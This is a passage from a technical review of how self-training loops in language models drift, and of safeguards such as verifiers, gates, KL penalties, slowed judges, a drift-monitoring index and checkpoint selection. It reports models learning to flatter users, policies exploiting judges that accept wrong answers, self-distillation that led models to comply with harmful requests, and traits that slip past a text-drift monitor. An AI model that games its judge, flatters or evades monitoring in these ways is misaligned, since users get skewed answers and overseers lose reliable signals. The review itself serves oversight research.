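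Reinforcement learning theory offers a way to train a policy and its critic together safely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises work by Borkar in 1997 and by Konda and Tsitsiklis in 2000 on learning at two speeds. If the critic learns much faster than the policy, it nearly finishes adjusting to the current policy before the policy changes again. The policy then receives approximately correct directions for improvement and converges to a point where no small change would improve it.

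The proof also requires that the critic can represent every direction in which the policy might change. The critic can still make errors, but only ones that don't affect which way the policy moves.

*CRESiST* (2026) applies this approach to translating speech while the speaker is still talking. The critic takes eight training steps for each one the policy takes. If each step left 70% of the critic's error, eight would leave about 6%. The paper derives a bound in which both the critic and the policy converge, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the loop will find the best overall solution or end up matching an ideal translator.

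These theorems don't imply that a fast critic is always safer. In the classic theory, the critic learns from rewards or costs that the environment supplies, so learning faster brings it closer to the true value of the policy's actions. A critic that learns from the loop's own judgments has no such target, so learning faster may only help it follow the policy's drift.

### Settling in the wrong place

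A loop can be very stable and still be wrong. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which a chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them to other users, whose messages then help train the next version. They argue that this can entrench false beliefs across a whole population.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, while the AI combines everyone's estimates. The AI weights each person's stated certainty by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's by λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice.

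On each trip from the people to the AI and back, this recycled certainty is multiplied by:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest measurements eventually outweigh all later evidence. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to push the product above 1. Simulated groups approached the true value when the product was 0.9, but at 1.1 all 15 groups settled on a false value.

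The model leaves out some ways to escape lock-in. Its users never notice that the AI is repeating their own views, and they never lower their trust in it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking would work against lock-in, as would abilities that an AI acquires independently of people. They also note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large N does not guarantee that the product exceeds 1.

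They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the copies received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority, so the simulation mainly shows that such a group can converge. The topics were also matters of opinion, so there was no correct answer to compare the group's views with.

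The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations from one year. After each of three updates to the GPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages took a downward turn. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among individual heavy users followed over time, all six measures indicated a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Other changes over time could explain some of the pattern. Even a confirmed loss of variety would not show that people had settled on something false, because opinions also become less varied when people converge on the truth.

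## Methods for keeping a loop stable, and how well they work

Every method for stabilising a loop holds something fixed, such as an answer key, the original model or a saved earlier version. Mixing human data into each round and restarting from the original model both do this. What a method holds fixed determines which kinds of drift it can limit. For example, checking answers with a calculator can keep bad arithmetic out of the training data, but it won't stop a model from learning to flatter.

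### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a loop that keeps every correct answer will train on the bad reasoning too. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, gives the example of a solution that works out 9 × 5 as 50 and still ends with the correct answer, 45. Zhang's method, Verified Self-Improvement, keeps a solution only if it passes four automatic checks:

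1. The final answer matches the known correct one.
2. A program recalculates every sum it can find in the text, and at least 80% of them are right.
3. No named quantity changes by more than half between mentions that are more than two steps apart.
4. Counts of people or objects are whole numbers and never negative.

Zhang ran five rounds with Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 7,473 school math problems, with eight solutions per problem in each round. The model initially scored 80.5% on test problems.

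| Solutions kept | Share kept in round 1 | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 12.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Those with the correct answer | 78% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 80% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those that pass all four checks | 52% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

Accuracy also rose on a harder set of problems, from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% for answer checking alone. However, Zhang didn't test a loop that discarded a random third of the correct solutions. That might also limit the damage, because smaller training sets mean fewer updates per round.

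The checks are looser than the method's name suggests. A solution with five sums can get one wrong and still pass. A solution with no recognisable sums passes the arithmetic check automatically, as about a fifth of the correct-answer solutions did in the first round.

When a model invents its own problems, the problems need checking as well. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, had Qwen3-4B write short Python programs and learn to predict their output. A strict gate let a program into the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the reward measured only how well the model's answers agreed with each other. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward the team tried. Even rewards based on the true output failed, because the training data filled up with programs whose output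 varied from run to run.

The team then let some of the failing programs through. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. Anyone watching only test accuracy would have had little warning of the collapse, because it was still 65% at a leak rate of 20% but 0.4% at 40%.

The exact thresholds are uncertain. In a separate run, the team opened a 5% leak after 150 steps, and by step 500 accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% with the strict gate. The same leak had done almost no harm when it was there from the start, so individual runs may vary a lot. But in the end, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs passed the strict gate, and learning stalled.

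### Value judgements have no proof checker

Chen and colleagues rank checks by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they never accept an invalid proof. Unit tests and other checks that run code come second because a wrong program can pass its tests. Learned judges are less reliable, and a model's own confidence is the weakest signal. Self-improvement has gone furthest where the checks are strongest, although Chen and colleagues say they noticed this pattern and did not measure it as a law.

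Judges can miss errors that a calculator would catch. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about five percentage points in accuracy when it was rewarded for matching the correct answers, but did not improve when a judge provided the reward. A smaller policy showed no clear gain from either reward.

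Value judgements have to rely on judges like these, and one partial remedy is to give the judge something to check answers against. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge receives a source document and a scoring guide, while the policy receives only the question. The policy's scores rose on held-out questions too, but the same judge awarded them, and nobody had yet compared its scores with human ratings. The judge can also use a document only to check whether an answer is faithful to it, not to decide how much risk a model ought to take.

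Chen and colleagues describe a further problem that no checker solves. A loop can have a reliable critic, varied outputs and stable scores while pursuing a goal that is no longer worthwhile. The loop's own measurements all look normal, so someone outside the loop has to question the goal.

### Teaching a verifier with the solution in view

Finding the flaw in a plausible proof is hard, but it gets easier with a correct proof to compare it with. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this difference to train a verifier, a critic that accepts or rejects a solution and explains what is wrong with it. The teacher and the student start as the same model. Both see a problem x and an attempted solution y, but only the teacher sees the reference solution, y\*. Training reduces:

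L = D( V(· | x, y) ‖ V\*(· | x, y, y\*) ) + λ L_verdict

V is the student's distribution over verdicts and written feedback, V\* is the teacher's, and D measures the difference between them. The second term rewards correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

This is a form of self-distillation, the kind of training that made models comply with harmful requests when it used the cue "Excellent". Here the extra context is a correct solution, so the student's feedback depends partly on something outside the model.

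Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier on problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. The model wrote a solution, then revised it in response to feedback for up to 20 rounds. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% when the untrained model checked itself, and 21.0% with the trained verifier. On mathematics problems that the model solved less than a fifth of the time, accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising from round to round even though accuracy did not improve.

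The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the solver using the verifier's feedback. They rewarded the solver only for correct final answers, so fooling the verifier earned it no extra reward. The solver's accuracy on first attempts also rose, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier of the two groups of mathematics problems, although earlier reinforcement learning had stopped helping.

Much of that improvement didn't depend on the trained verifier. Across both groups, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the untrained model gave itself feedback. Most of the gain seems to have come from the answer key used for the reward. The trained verifier helped more after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-feedback.

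The experiment trained the solver for only one round against a frozen verifier. Over more rounds, the solver might start making mistakes that were absent from the verifier's training data. Wu and Raghunathan also leave open whether the method extends to open-ended questions. For a value judgement, the reference would have to be somebody's considered opinion, and the verifier would learn that person's blind spots along with their standards.

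### Penalties for leaving the original model

Another approach limits how far the policy can move, whatever the critic prefers. Developers choose a reference model, π_ref, and train the policy π to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the price of diverging from the reference model. The best policy under this objective makes each answer y more or less common according to its reward r(y):

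π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

With a fixed reference and a fixed reward, the policy stops at this point however long training continues. But suppose developers make each round's finished model the reference for the next round. After t rounds, the policy is:

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)/β)

As with repeated selection, resetting the reference model after every round gives the same result after t rounds as a single round with a penalty 1/t as strong. For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers flatter the user, and the reward favours flattery enough to multiply its odds by 1.65 per round. With the original model as a fixed reference, flattery levels off at 1.6%, but with a reset after every round, it reaches 60% after ten rounds. The KL divergence from the original model reaches 2.1, but a team that checked only the penalty in each round would see ten small changes, because the divergence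 from the previous model never exceeds about 0.03.

The penalty for diverging from a fixed reference can also stay low when the model changes greatly on a rare kind of prompt, because the penalty is an average over prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns medication and the model's answers to those prompts change completely, with a divergence of 5, the average rises by only 0.005.

A penalty also restrains only the updates that include it. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained two versions of a small coding model. One learned only from whether its programs passed their tests. The other also learned to compare programs and repair faulty ones, using the same set of adjustable weights. Both were penalized for diverging from the original model, and the penalty was slightly higher for the second version. After five rounds, the second version's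 divergence was still about 34 times as large as the first's (0.082 against 0.0024). The penalty was part of the reinforcement learning phase, but the objective for the extra tasks did not include one.

The second model's success rate kept rising on training problems but fell from 79.6% to 77.1% on a separate benchmark. That drop is about four problems out of 164 in a single run, so it is much weaker evidence than the difference in divergence. In a shorter test, the researchers doubled the penalty and cut the weight of the extra training by more than two-thirds. Divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.014, but the test can't show which change was responsible.

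Pu and colleagues used a penalty in all their runs, but the ungated runs on Python programs still collapsed. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, though it would probably have slowed learning.

Developers can also make the steps smaller with each round. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) proves that the effect of one mistaken reward fades over time if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Shrinking steps offer less protection against a bias that recurs in every round, because the step sizes add up in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, though slowly.

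### How fast the critic should change

A frozen critic goes out of date, and one that learns from the policy's outputs can drift along with the policy. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) looked for a better update speed for the critic, which it calls the judge, in a toy model small enough to calculate everything exactly. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that the judge has no access to. The policy and judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts with a rough estimate of quality from earlier training.

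When both updated at every step, true quality rose in the first round and then mostly stopped. By the third round the policy was producing nearly the same output every time, yet the judge's scores went on rising. Sarr then tried several remedies:

| Method | Final true quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updates at every step | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
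| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updates once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Same, with outside correction | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Constant access to true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The outside correction used true quality labels for a random 5% of outputs. Slowing the judge helped more than adding judges, and a few true labels helped a little more.

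This result comes from a toy system that doesn't involve language, and the differences are less certain than they look in the table. Sarr tried several settings for most of the methods and reported the best one for each. One of the five runs of the basic loop got stuck at a much lower quality than the rest. Averaging several judges avoided such failures but didn't raise the quality of good runs. If slower updates also avoided such failures, that could account for about half of their advantage over the basic loop.

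Larger experiments suggest that timing matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the critic's speed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a policy and a scoring guide in turns, with a frozen judge applying the guide. It switches to training the guide when the policy's rewards stop separating good answers from bad ones, which worked better than the best fixed schedule. The policy's turns averaged 27 steps in the first half of training and 21 in the second, so one speed may not suit a whole run.

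In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a small model alternated between learning to solve problems and learning to check solutions. Its average accuracy rose from 20.2% to 22.7%, and alternating worked better than mixing both tasks in each update. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept its judge frozen so that the standard wouldn't change during training, and left slow updates to the judge for future work. Both papers measured task performance, so they don't show whether updating the judge slowly protects a model's values.

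### Monitoring with the Goal Drift Index

*SAHOO* combines several alarms with rules for stopping. Sahoo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise its answers for up to 20 cycles, using prompts built from feedback on the previous answer. After each cycle, their system calculates a Goal Drift Index, which compares the current answer with the first one:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

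Each component measures a distance. The meaning component turns both answers into vectors and measures the angle between them. The distribution component measures how far recent answers as a group have moved from the earliest ones. The structure component compares features such as length, lists and code blocks, and the vocabulary component compares word frequencies. The team chose the weights to match human labels of drift on a small calibration set, and put the alarm threshold at 0.44.

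The system also checks explicit constraints, such as valid code or no invented facts, and estimates the risk that quality will fall back:

R = Φ( (Q_max − δ − Q̂) / σ )

Here Q_max is the best quality so far, Q̂ is the quality forecast for the next cycle, based on the trend, σ is the past variation, δ is the smallest drop that matters, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Q_max is 0.80, Q̂ is 0.78, σ is 0.04 and δ is 0.05, the risk is about 23%. The process stops if the index or the risk passes its threshold, if an answer breaks every constraint, or if quality has stopped changing.

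| Tasks (63 of each) | Quality, first and last | Mean index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| School mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Of the three, truthfulness is the closest to a value, and it improved least. Every violation was a lapse in truthfulness, most often because the model made something up.

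The study had no comparison run without the safeguards, so these results don't show that they worked. Some of the figures also conflict. The paper reports in one place that 91.5% of tasks converged and in another that 27.5% did. It also reports 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although tasks were supposed to stop when they converged, which took about eight cycles on average.

Even a well-tested version of the index would be a poor guide to values. The meaning component can contribute at most 0.38, so a complete reversal of meaning would not reach the threshold unless the wording, format or distribution changed too. For example, a model's earlier advice that a patient keep taking a medicine and its current advice to stop may share nearly every word.

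Some changes may not appear in the monitored text at all. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies learned from a judge's scores on strings of numbers or syllables and could pick up the judge's traits, such as a preference between elephants and tigers. The effects were small and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Still, no index of how the number strings changed would have revealed a preference about animals, because detecting one requires asking the policy about animals directly.

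The index is more useful as a cheap alarm, because a high score can tell people which answers to read.

### Choosing an earlier version

If a loop has already gone wrong, developers can return to a version from before the problem began. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) compares this with steering the loop as it runs. The researchers, at Massachusetts General Hospital, had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite its own prompt seven times to get better at finding symptoms in patients' notes. They used 200 notes for development and another 200 for testing.

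The loop swung between extremes, loosening its criteria after it missed cases and tightening them after false alarms. Brain fog appeared in only 3% of notes, so some versions were at least 95% accurate even though they found no cases.

The team tried two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent watched each round and told the system to change direction when results stopped improving. In the second, a selector chose the version with the best development score after all seven rounds had finished. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

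| Symptom | Last version | Guiding agent | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

About six notes in each set mentioned brain fog. The guiding agent scored 0.47 for this symptom on the development notes and zero on the test notes, so it had fitted the prompt to the few development cases.

The selector chose the first version for all three symptoms, so stopping after one round would have worked just as well. For brain fog, it missed the second version, which was better and scored 0.44. These results are good evidence for keeping early versions, but they don't show much about how well a selector can tell versions apart.

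In Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the guiding agent beat the unsteered loop's last version on two of the three symptoms and matched the selector on one, so the paper goes too far in drawing the broader conclusion that people shouldn't steer a chaotic process. Steering can also work well in training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward with several components and a controller that reduces the weight of any component that starts to dominate. Without the controller, the policy's win rate fell by 8 to 9 points between the second and fifth passes through the data. With it, the policy kept improving after the uncontrolled runs had begun to decline. The controller had a continuous measurement of what was going wrong, whereas the guiding agent had scores from a few positive cases.

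Choosing among saved versions of a model protects its values only if the selection test measures them. Selecting by accuracy alone will return the most accurate version, even if that version also flatters users the most.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Strongest evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Self-Improvement | Answer key, calculator and simple rules | 91.0% accuracy after five rounds, against 85.8% with answer checks alone (Zhang) | Lets some wrong sums through and needs known answers |
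| Gate on self-made problems | Requirement that programs run and give repeatable output | At least 67% accuracy with the gate, under 1% without (Pu and colleagues) | Learning stalls when few new problems pass |
| Self-Trained Verification | Reference solutions | 21.0% on the hardest science questions, against 2.1% with an untrained verifier (Wu and Raghunathan) | Needs reference solutions, and the solver may outgrow a frozen verifier |
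| Reference-model penalty | Original model | Divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.014 with a stronger penalty and less extra training (Batjargal and Tomuro) | Misses rare changes, unpenalised updates and drift across resets |
| Slower critic | Critic's standard between updates | Quality of 1.91 against 1.59 in a toy model (Sarr) | The critic still drifts, and larger tests don't isolate its speed |
| *SAHOO* | First answer and written constraints | Quality rose on 189 tasks while the mean index stayed below 0.44, with no control run (Sahoo and colleagues) | Can miss a reversal of meaning in similar words |
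| Choosing an earlier version | Saved versions and a development set | F1 of 0.72 for chest pain, against 0.60 for the last version (Cagan and colleagues) | Picks badly when the development set has few relevant cases |
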